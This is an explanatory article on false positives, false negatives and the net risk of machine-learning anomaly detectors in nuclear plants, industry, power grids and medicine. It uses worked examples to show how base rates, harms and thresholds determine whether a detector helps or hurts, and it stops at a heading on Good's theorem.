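# False Positives, False Negatives and the Net Risk of AI Anomaly Detectors

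## What an anomaly detector does and the four outcomes of its decisions

An anomaly detector scores incoming data for how unusual they are and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers run them on reactors, engines, heating networks and production lines, and security staff run them on computer networks. Many now rely on machine learning. The software learns from records of normal operation and flags whatever departs from them, so nobody has to write down what a fault looks like.

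*Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection* (Heberlein, 2007) traces anomaly detection in computer security to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who reasoned that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal use should reveal an intruder. The rival approach, signature detection, searches for patterns on a list of known attacks. An anomaly detector needs no list and can in principle catch a fault or an attack that nobody has seen before. But many unusual events are harmless, so the detector will sometimes raise false alarms. It will also sometimes miss something serious. Whether the detector makes a plant or a patient safer depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it causes.

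### How a learned detector works

*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia et al., 2025), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an anomaly detector that NRC researchers built partly to help the agency's staff understand the technology. It monitors the two recirculation pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. The researchers ran a training simulator of the reactor at full power for about four hours and recorded its state once a second. They kept seven of the 46 recorded quantities: reactor power, plus the flow rate and the upper and lower seal pressures of each pump. They then split the record into overlapping windows of 10, 15 or 20 seconds, each starting one second after the last.

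The autoencoder trained on these windows is a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. The NRC version uses long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which suit sequential data because they carry information from one time step to the next. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt window closely matches the original. Because the middle of the network is narrower than its ends, the network has to use regularities in the data, such as the way reactor power follows pump flow.

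The autoencoder never saw a fault in training. When a seal fails or a pump runs away, the seven signals stop fitting together in the familiar way and the network rebuilds them badly. The size of that failure is the score. Villarreal and colleagues use the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a reading, $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's reconstruction of it and $N$ is the number of readings. A large error raises an alarm. A second network then guesses which of six malfunctions is under way. It has no category for normal operation and would name a malfunction whatever data it received, so it depends on the autoencoder to screen out normal windows first.

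### The threshold

The NRC autoencoder's error on normal data averaged 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.061. The team first set the threshold for flagging an anomaly at the highest error from normal operation. This was too sensitive because random variation alone could push normal data above the threshold, so they doubled it. The highest normal error is at least as large as the average, so the doubled threshold is at least ten standard deviations above the average. Smaller malfunctions produced smaller errors, so such a high threshold makes them harder to catch.

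Other designers use a formula. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of engine data, sets the threshold at

$$\tau = \mu + \lambda\sigma,$$

the mean error on healthy training data plus a multiple $\lambda$ of its standard deviation. With the paper's sample value of $\lambda = 2.5$, the NRC figures would give a threshold of about 0.77, far below the one the NRC team settled on. The heating-network detector in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) has its threshold at the 99th percentile of training scores. One training score in a hundred lies above that line by construction, so if later normal data resemble the training data, about 1% of normal cases will trip it. The same system has a counter that goes up with each anomalous reading and down with each normal one, which stops a single odd reading from counting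 as a fault.

Each of these rules is a way of setting the detector's threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. At the lowest setting the detector flags every case and misses nothing, and at the highest it flags nothing. Engineers plot the results at different thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the share of real anomalies caught on one axis and the share of normal cases flagged on the other. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so the designer needs better signals or a better model to improve the curve itself. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, prefer detectors that output a score to those that output only a yes or no, because a score lets the user decide which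 error to tolerate.

Changing a detector's threshold cannot fix a mismatch between what is unusual and what is dangerous. At SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, staff push copper wires into the fuel assemblies by hand to measure how neutrons are distributed. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on those measurements to detect badly inserted wires. Such a wire can mislead people who rely on the measurement, but it is not a fault in the reactor core. The NRC monitor has a similar limitation. It was trained only on full-power operation, so it could flag a planned period at reduced power, and it would miss a leak that does not disturb the seven signals.

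### Four outcomes and four rates

A detector's decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it raises an alarm and whether there is an anomaly. A true positive is an alarm when there is an anomaly, and a false positive is an alarm when there is none. A true negative is no alarm when there is no anomaly, and a false negative is no alarm when there is one. "Positive" means that the detector raised an alarm, not that the result is good.

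Four rates follow from the counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

- Sensitivity is the share of real anomalies that trigger an alarm, TP / (TP + FN). Kgolobe and colleagues, like most of the machine-learning literature, call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP).
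- The base rate is how often real anomalies occur among all the cases the detector judges, (TP + FN) divided by the total.

The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that a detector flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. A detector can have a false positive rate of 1% even when nearly all its alarms are false.

Labels also need checking, because some papers reverse them. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) tested whether NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to reactor operators, could predict if the fuel would stay below a temperature limit. They use "positive" to mean "safe", so their false positive is an unsafe state that NAMAC predicts to be safe, which is usually called a miss. They therefore want the false positive rate to be the lower of the two error rates.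 Anyone who compared that rate with other detectors' false positive rates would mistake missed dangers for nuisance alarms.

### An example plant

In a hypothetical plant, a detector makes one decision every hour, or 8,760 a year. Two real anomalies occur each year, each filling exactly one of those hours. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, about the rate a 99th-percentile threshold should give.

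The detector catches 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 of the two anomalies and misses 0.2. It flags 1% of the 8,758 normal hours, or about 87.6, and leaves the rest unflagged. These are yearly averages, so 0.2 misses means one missed anomaly every five years.

| Outcome | What happens | Example plant, per year | NAMAC's label for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Alarm during a real anomaly | 1.8 | True negative |
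| False negative | Silence during a real anomaly | 0.2 | False positive |
| False positive | Alarm with no anomaly | 87.6 | False negative |
| True negative | Silence with no anomaly | 8,670.4 | True positive |

The detector raises about 89.4 alarms a year, of which 1.8 are correct, a precision of 2%. Staff hear a false alarm roughly every four days and a true one about every seven months.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The detector is right in 99.0% of its decisions, but a detector that raised no alarms all year would be right in 8,758 hours out of 8,760, or 99.98%.

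### The base-rate fallacy

In the example plant, most alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate are false, because the base rate is only one hour in 4,380. Most people who hear those two percentages leave out the base rate and expect an alarm to be right most of the time. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of it for detectors.

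He starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people.

Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and treats every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events. A false positive rate of one in a thousand produces about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are correct even if the detector never misses. For two-thirds of alarms to be correct, a detector that never misses would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000. At that rate,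 reducing sensitivity to 70% only lowers precision from 66% to 58%. Axelsson acknowledges that his intrusion figures are assumptions, but the conclusion does not rely on their exact values. When real events are rare, precision depends mostly on how well the detector suppresses false alarms.

The general relation is Bayes' theorem. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

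In the example plant, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.2%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to 17%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, or about one false alarm every 4,900 normal hours. If the plant instead had 100 anomalies a year, the original detector would reach a precision of 51%. Low base rates are common in industry. Wheat and colleagues note that the anomaly rate in mass manufacturing can easily fall below 1%.

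An alarm that is usually wrong still carries information. In the example plant, an alarm raises the chance that a given hour is anomalous from one in 4,380 to about one in 50. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about one in 43,000, but the hour was very probably normal to begin with.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. Heberlein compares two hypothetical intrusion detectors that both catch 85% of attacks. One classifies whole program runs and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The other classifies individual system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and has a false positive rate of 0.001%. The second detector's alarms are correct only half as often (0.8% against 1.7%), even though its false positive rate is a hundred times lower, because each program run makes 200 system calls and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

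The number of false alarms also depends on how flagged readings are grouped. In *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026), an autoencoder flagged 18 of 966 normal windows of radar data, or 1.9%, but the 18 formed only six separate events, so an investigator would count six alarms. The plant example avoids this problem by assuming one decision an hour and anomalies that last an hour. If the plant's detector made a decision every minute and still flagged 1% of normal minutes, it would flag more than 5,000 of them a year, and the number of alarms the staff heard would depend on how the software grouped them.

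### Advice, automatic action and risk

The effect of an alarm depends on who or what responds to it. The NRC monitor is one of a class of tools that alert staff, who then decide whether to inspect or repair anything. Other detectors act by themselves. Lin and colleagues describe one check in NAMAC both ways. The check compares the fuel temperature NAMAC predicted with the temperature its diagnostic model infers from the sensors. In one place they say it alerts the operator and recommends a SCRAM, an emergency shutdown of the reactor, but in their simulator procedure it injects the SCRAM signal directly. A false alarm may lead to no action if a person reviews it first, but with direct injection it causes a spurious trip, an automatic shutdown when nothing was wrong.

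In 2007, Heberlein calculated that 499 in 500 alarms would be wrong for a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate, facing one attack per 100,000 events. He warned that connecting such a detector to an automated response could be disastrous. Human responses need a policy too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Regulators are still working out how to treat the difference between automated and human responses. In May 2026, Iyengar, in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, listed levels of autonomy among the topics of an evaluation framework that the NRC was still developing for machine-learning monitors.

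Risk, in the sense safety engineers use, is frequency multiplied by severity. Each of the four outcomes happens so many times a year and does so much harm each time, and the products add up:

$$R = \sum_{i} f_i \times h_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ the average harm when it occurs. The baseline risk is the expected yearly harm without the detector, with every existing safeguard still in place. Subtracting it from the expected yearly harm with the detector gives the net effect, and a positive figure means that the detector has made things worse.

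Error rates measure how often a detector is wrong, but not how much harm each error does. Wheat and colleagues contrast a factory test that misses dangerous bacteria in food, which can put customers in hospital, with one that misses a bubble in the paint. The two tests could have the same sensitivity. In the example plant, each of the 87.6 false positives a year might take up a few minutes of an engineer's time, or each might cause an emergency shutdown.

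## How the harm from each outcome is estimated and added up

The base rate and the detector's error rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The harm from each outcome depends largely on what people and machines do after an alarm, or fail to do when there is no alarm. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) therefore evaluated warning systems by combining a model of the signals with a model of how people respond to them, and compared the result with other ways of managing the same risk.

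### What each outcome can cost

A true alarm rarely prevents all the damage, because some of it happens before anyone can act and some problems have no remedy. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recalls a study of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles that she delivered to NASA in 1990. She estimated that the tiles would cause an accident on about 1 in 1,000 flights. Astronauts in orbit had no way to repair a gap in the tiles, so even a perfect detector of missing tiles could only have warned them of the danger.

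The response to a true alarm can also do harm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a stroke or another serious side effect. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it removes one percentage point of heart-attack risk and adds one point of side-effect risk. For a drug twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%. So the harm estimate for a true alarm has to average over responses that work, responses that come too late or do damage, and alarms that staff ignore.

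A false alarm creates the hazards of a response without preventing any damage. At an automated border gate, it delays an innocent traveller for a manual check. Lai and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy*, report that such gates already sent about three people in ten to an officer, and expected that adding a watchlist of faces could raise this to five or more. In a power grid, a false warning of instability leads operators to pay for unnecessary preventive action. In a nuclear plant, a false alarm might cause a shutdown or send a worker into a radiation area to inspect a healthy pump.

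False alarms also take up attention, even when the detector has no safety function. According to *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a non-safety AI system with a high false positive rate may stress operators or other plant systems and so increase risk. The harm per false alarm may rise with the number of false alarms, because an engineer who can properly investigate one a month cannot do the same for ten a day.

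False alarms are not always easy to identify. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) describes alarms at a reactor site that many models raised and the researchers had scored as false positives. They then checked the dates against records from France's nuclear safety authority and oceanographic institute. An alarm in March 2007 coincided with high river flow followed by a peak spring tide, which together make clogging likely, and staff may have intervened before the reactor had to shut down. Two others coincided with scheduled shutdowns. Treating all three as equally harmful false alarms would penalise the detector for what may have been a useful warning.

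The harm from a miss depends on what other checks exist. Wheat and colleagues compare two production lines. In one, a second inspection catches the detector's misses, so false positives may matter more because they waste good products. In the other, products leave the factory straight after screening, so a miss reaches the customer.

A miss can also be worse than having no detector. Staff who would otherwise have checked the gauges may assume that all is well when the detector raises no alarm. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) discusses an AI that alerts an operator when it disagrees with the operator's decision. If operators rely on it too much to find their mistakes, they may come to trust it with the whole task and lose the skill to do it themselves. They would then be less likely than before to catch a fault that the AI misses.

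Correct silence is by far the most common outcome and usually does no harm. It becomes harmful when managers treat months of silence as a reason to inspect less often or run the plant harder. The International RegLab Project, in which nuclear regulators, operators and technologists test new technologies on hypothetical cases, recently considered an AI anomaly detector for live plant data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists better safety margins and lower operating costs among the potential benefits. These benefits can conflict, because a plant that uses its extra margin to run harder loses the protection that margin gave. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify operating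 closer to the plant's limits.

### The four-term sum and the baseline

With $n$ for the yearly number of each outcome and $h$ for its mean harm, the risk with the detector is

$$R_{\text{with}} = n_{TP}h_{TP} + n_{FN}h_{FN} + n_{FP}h_{FP} + n_{TN}h_{TN}.$$

If the detector makes $N$ decisions a year, with base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$, the four counts are

$$n_{TP}=Nbs,\quad n_{FN}=Nb(1-s),\quad n_{FP}=N(1-b)f,\quad n_{TN}=N(1-b)(1-f).$$

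The baseline risk is $R_0 = Nb\,h_0$, where $h_0$ is the mean harm from an anomaly when there is no detector. The net effect is the difference,

$$\Delta = R_{\text{with}} - R_0.$$

If the detector does not change the number of anomalies, the same quantity can be written as

$$\Delta = -\,n_{TP}(h_0-h_{TP}) + n_{FN}(h_{FN}-h_0) + n_{FP}h_{FP} + n_{TN}h_{TN}.$$

The first term is the harm the detector prevents. The other three are its induced risk, meaning harm that would not have happened without the detector or the response to it. A miss adds only the harm beyond what the anomaly would have caused without the detector.

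Existing safeguards stay in place in both terms of the subtraction, so $h_0$ is the harm that still occurs despite the operators' rounds, the ordinary alarms and the emergency shutdown system. If the baseline were zero harm, even an excellent detector would look harmful, because some damage would still occur. Using an unprotected plant as the baseline would credit the detector with preventing damage that the existing safeguards already prevent.

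A detector can improve on the baseline and still be a poor choice. British nuclear operators are legally required to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Adelard conclude that an operator must show both that the AI removes more risk than it introduces and that it is preferable to conventional alternatives. They expect this to be difficult if ordinary software already does the job reliably. They also consider an AI that detects faults early and runs alongside the existing protection. That protection may make the AI's misses safe, but Adelard warn that extra spurious trips may cancel the benefit of installing the AI.

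The counts are not always easy to get. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, note that papers on AI models rarely give the figure needed to work out the true negatives. They show how to recover the false positives from sensitivity and precision instead:

$$n_{FP} = Nbs\,\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The precision in this formula has to be calculated at the plant's own base rate. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) reports a precision of 99.97% for a bearing-fault detector in a test where about two-thirds of the time windows were faulty. A detector with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have a precision of about 28% in the example plant, where one hour in 4,380 is anomalous.

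### The example plant with harms attached

Suppose an anomaly in the example plant does 10 units of harm on average without the detector. If the detector catches it, the harm falls to 2 units, which covers the remaining damage and the hazards of the response. If the detector misses it, the harm is 14 units, because staff rely on the detector and react later than they would without it. A false alarm does 0.1 units of harm, and a correct silence does none. With two anomalies a year, the baseline risk is 20 units a year.

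| Outcome | Number per year | Harm each | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| False negative | 0.2 | 14 | 2.8 |
| False positive | 87.6 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| True negative | 8,670.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the detector | | | 15.2 |
| Baseline | | | 20.0 |

The detector lowers the plant's risk by a net 4.8 units a year, or about a quarter. It does so even though 98% of its alarms are false and these false alarms are now the plant's largest source of harm.

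If the false positive rate doubles to 2%, false alarms cause 17.5 units of harm instead of 8.8, and the total harm rises to 23.9. The plant would then be safer without the detector, even though the detector's sensitivity has not changed and its precision has only fallen from 2% to 1%.

Setting $\Delta = 0$, with no harm from correct silence, gives the break-even false positive rate:

$$f^{*} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{h_0 - s\,h_{TP} - (1-s)\,h_{FN}}{h_{FP}}.$$

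For the plant, the break-even value is about 1.55%, or 136 false alarms a year. Every other input has a break-even value too. In the table below, one input changes at a time and the rest stay the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 1.55% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Anomalies per year | 2 | 1.3 |
| Harm per false alarm | 0.1 | 0.155 |
| Harm per miss | 14 | 38 |
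| Harm per correctly silent hour | 0 | 0.0006 |

The harm per miss could more than double and the detector would still have a net benefit, because it misses only one anomaly every five years. The net benefit is much more sensitive to the harm per false alarm, and would disappear if that harm were 0.16 units instead of 0.1.

The last row shows the risk of assuming that correct silence does no harm. The detector is correctly silent for 8,670 hours a year, so a harm of less than a thousandth of a unit in each of those hours would cancel the whole benefit. Such a harm would be impossible to measure hour by hour but would show up as a yearly total, for example as extra wear that went unnoticed because the plant had cut its inspections.

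Confidence in the detector could also change the number of anomalies. If managers ran the plant closer to its limits and anomalies rose from 2 to about 3.5 a year, the harm with the detector would be back at 20 units. The detector would still catch 90% of the anomalies, and its error rates would be unchanged.

Published cost formulas often have only two terms, one for each kind of error. In the plant, that would leave out the 3.6 units from anomalies the detector catches and overstate the yearly saving as 8.4 units instead of 4.8. Lai and Yanushkevich start from a two-term formula for border watchlists but rearrange it incorrectly. In their example, missing a wanted person costs ten times as much as stopping an innocent one, and the prior probability in the formula is 0.1. The original formula weights the false positive rate at 0.9 times the false negative rate. The rearranged version inverts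 the cost ratio, which raises that weight to 90 times.

### The best threshold

The plant's engineers can choose the false positive rate, within limits, by moving the threshold. Signal detection theory, developed for separating signals from noise, gives a rule for where to set it.

Suppose that, given the latest data $x$, the probability of an anomaly is $p$. The expected harm of raising an alarm is $p\,h_{TP} + (1-p)\,h_{FP}$, and the expected harm of staying silent is $p\,h_{FN} + (1-p)\,h_{TN}$. Raising the alarm is better when

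$$p\,(h_{FN}-h_{TP}) > (1-p)\,(h_{FP}-h_{TN}).$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an anomaly given the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are during an anomaly than during normal operation:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid\text{anomaly})}{P(x\mid\text{normal})}.$$

Substituting this into the inequality gives the rule: alarm when

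$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{anomaly})}{P(x\mid\text{normal})} > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{h_{FP}-h_{TN}}{h_{FN}-h_{TP}}.$$

In the plant, the odds against an anomaly are 4,379 to 1 and the ratio of harms is 0.1 to 12. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 36.5, so the detector should raise an alarm when the data are at least 36.5 times as probable during an anomaly as during normal operation. This threshold corresponds to the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 36.5.

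Expressed as a probability, the same threshold is 1 in 121, or about 0.8%. The plant should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an anomaly is higher than that. At the threshold, it accepts 120 false alarms for each extra anomaly caught, because catching an anomaly prevents 12 units of harm and a false alarm causes 0.1.

Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies the same reasoning to the fable. It puts the cost of responding at $60, for an hour of six villagers' time, and the loss from an attack at three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought there was at least a 10% chance of an attack, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then have been false. The villagers lost patience when about 67% of his alarms were false. In a later version of the model, in their *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, the share of people who respond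 depends on the false alarm rate, so the best threshold has to allow for the trust lost with each extra false alarm.

Grid operators need a threshold that can change with the weather. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a grid would stay within safe limits if a particular fault occurred, such as the loss of a transmission line. Their rule is to treat the grid as secure only if that probability is greater than

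$$z = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,q}{C_{\text{miss}}\,q + C_{\text{false}}\,(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the fault and the two costs are those of a missed alarm and a false one. If a missed alarm costs 100 times as much as a false one and the fault has a 10% chance of occurring, the classifier must be 92% sure that the grid is secure. If a storm raises that chance to 30%, it must be 98% sure. The operator can make this change immediately without retraining the classifier.

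Cremer and Strbac also use the expected cost of an error to decide which predictions to check. A full simulation of the grid is reliable but too slow to run for every case, so they rank the classifier's predictions by the risk of relying on each one and simulate the riskiest first until the computing time runs out. This reduces the total harm without improving the classifier.

The method needs a score that behaves like a probability, which it gets by calibrating the classifier's output against cases with known answers. An autoencoder trained only on normal data cannot provide such a score. The likelihood ratio compares how common a score is during a fault with how common it is during normal operation, and the autoencoder has no fault data from which to estimate the former. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* describes the same imbalance in its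 bearing detector, which had no examples of faults in the machine it was meant to protect. The training procedure limits the false alarm rate on the normal training data, but nothing comparable limits the misses.

A detector may not be worth having even with the best threshold, because the rule only compares an alarm with silence from a detector that staff already rely on. It leaves out the option of having no detector. When the plant's false positive rate is 2%, about 1% of its alarms are correct, which is above the 0.8% threshold, so staff are right to respond to them. If they ignored every alarm but still relied on the detector's silence, each anomaly would do 14 units of harm, or 28 a year. Responding to alarms reduces the yearly harm to 23.9 units, but removing the detector would reduce it to 20.

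### Decision curve analysis

Medical researchers face the same problem when they decide whether a diagnostic test is worth using. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. It uses a quantity called net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues define per patient. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = s\,b - f\,(1-b)\,w.$$

The weight $w$ comes from the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would intervene. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so $w$ is 1/9. This doctor regards missing a dangerous cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the weight as the loss from treating a healthy person divided by the benefit from treating a sick one. The loss corresponds to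 $h_{FP}-h_{TN}$ in the threshold rule above, and the benefit to $h_{FN}-h_{TP}$.

Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, in a group of men where 10% have a dangerous cancer. Among 100 men, the test finds four of the ten cancers and sends nine other men for an unnecessary biopsy. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3, which is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving all 100 men a biopsy has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0, the same as giving no one a biopsy.

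Which option is better depends on the patient. At a threshold of 2%, which would suit someone very worried about cancer, a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 8.2 per 100 men, compared with 3.8 for the test. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can find the threshold that matches their priorities.

Researchers still have to choose a sensible range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, partly because they are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5%. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit only when the bleeding rate is above the threshold, so starting at 5% assumes that treating every patient would do more harm than good. That may well be true, but researchers can't establish it from the bleeding rate alone.

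Decision curve analysis gives nearly the right answer for the example plant. Compared with having no detector, catching an anomaly prevents 8 units of harm and a false alarm causes 0.1, so $w$ is 1/80. The net benefit is 1.8 − 87.6/80, or about 0.7 true positives a year, which is equivalent to preventing 5.6 units of harm. The correct figure, from the four-term sum, is 4.8 units.

The difference comes from misses. Decision curve analysis, the standard method, treats a patient with a false negative result like a patient who never had the test. In the plant, a missed anomaly does 4 units more harm than it would have done without the detector, so 0.2 misses a year add 0.8 units. The break-even false positive rate is therefore 1.55% by the full sum, compared with 1.64% by decision curve analysis. The gap is small here because misses are rare. It would be larger for a detector that people trusted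 heavily despite its low sensitivity.

The method can also account for harm from the test itself. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 50, the analyst subtracts 1/50 from the net benefit. For a plant, the equivalent would be a small cost for each decision the detector makes, such as sensor upkeep.

### Why accuracy and F1 cannot give the sign

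Most papers on anomaly detectors do not report net benefit or expected harm. They report accuracy or the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,n_{TP}}{2\,n_{TP}+n_{FP}+n_{FN}}.$$

Cremer and Strbac point out that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally severe. F1 does too, because its denominator gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. But in the plant, a miss does 140 times as much harm as a false alarm. Neither accuracy nor F1 includes the baseline, so neither can show whether the detector is better than having no detector.

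The table compares four detectors for the example plant. Each outcome has the same harm for every detector, on the assumption that staff rely on all four equally.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Harm per year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarms | 99.98% | 0 | 28.0 | +8.0 |
| Sensitivity 90%, false positive rate 1% | 99.0% | 0.039 | 15.2 | −4.8 |
| Sensitivity 90%, false positive rate 2% | 98.0% | 0.020 | 23.9 | +3.9 |
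| Sensitivity 50%, false positive rate 0.55% | 99.4% | 0.039 | 20.8 | +0.8 |

The detector with 50% sensitivity has the same F1 score as the original and better accuracy, but it raises risk, while the original lowers it. The detector that never sounds an alarm has the best accuracy but does the most harm.

Most researchers would abandon a detector with an F1 score of 0.039, but a useless detector can score highly if the test data contain enough faults. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* notes that a detector that alarmed on every window in the bearing test, where two-thirds of the windows were faulty, would have an F1 score of about 0.80. In the example plant, the same detector would raise 8,758 false alarms a year and do about 880 units of harm.

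The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has a similar weakness. It measures how well a model ranks abnormal cases above normal ones, whatever the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* cites a real comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so the AUC alone could not show which model would lead to better decisions.

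These measures are still useful for comparing models on the same data during development. If a study also published the model's sensitivity and false positive rate, each plant could calculate the net effect using its own base rate and harms.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

Adding up the harms in the example plant requires a difficult judgement that the units don't show. An anomaly may injure people, while a false alarm may only interrupt production, so someone has to decide how many hours of lost production are as bad as an injury. This problem doesn't arise in the fable because sheep and villagers' time both have a price, although a real shepherd boy would also have had to consider his own safety.

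*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which each true positive earns a profit and each false positive incurs a loss. The same paper notes that in most applications neither the profit nor the loss can be measured. Cremer and Strbac also describe the costs in their threshold rule as difficult to estimate, although the cost of a missed alarm would ideally be the expected economic cost of a power cut to customers.

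The choice of exchange rate can determine whether a detector counts as worthwhile. Suppose all the harm from anomalies in the plant is injury and all the harm from false alarms is lost production. If the managers give injuries twice as much weight, the break-even false positive rate doubles to 3.1%, and the detector with a 2% rate changes from harmful to worthwhile, even though the detector and the plant are the same as before.

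A single total also doesn't show who bears the harm, or whether the same people benefit. At the border, false alarms harm innocent travellers and misses harm the public. In a plant, the owner may gain from fewer breakdowns while maintenance workers take on the risk of extra inspections.

Averages also hide rare disasters. A mean harm of 14 units per miss could describe misses that all do moderate damage, or a thousand misses of which 999 do nothing and one does 14,000 units of harm. Both cases contribute equally to the four-term sum, but a regulator, an insurer or a town near the plant might not consider them equally bad.

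Analysts can keep more of this information by adding up each kind of harm separately before combining them. If anomalies cause only injuries and false alarms cause only lost production, the original detector reduces injury harm from 20 units a year to 6.4 and adds 8.8 units of lost production. Analysts would not need an exchange rate between harms if the detector reduced all of them, but it increases lost production, so someone has to decide whether preventing 13.6 units of injury is worth 8.8 units of lost production. The net effect of −4.8 answers this only because the choice of units already determined how injuries are weighed against lost production.

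## When a detector that is often wrong raises overall risk

In the example plant, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% raised the yearly harm from 20 units to 23.9. This does not contradict a well-known theorem in decision theory, because the plant does not meet the theorem's assumptions. If getting information does no harm and uses no resources, and the person who receives it is free to ignore it, it cannot make that person's decisions worse on average. Even an unreliable alarm is information, so the theorem would apply to it if those assumptions held. *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, gives a short proof.

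### Good's theorem

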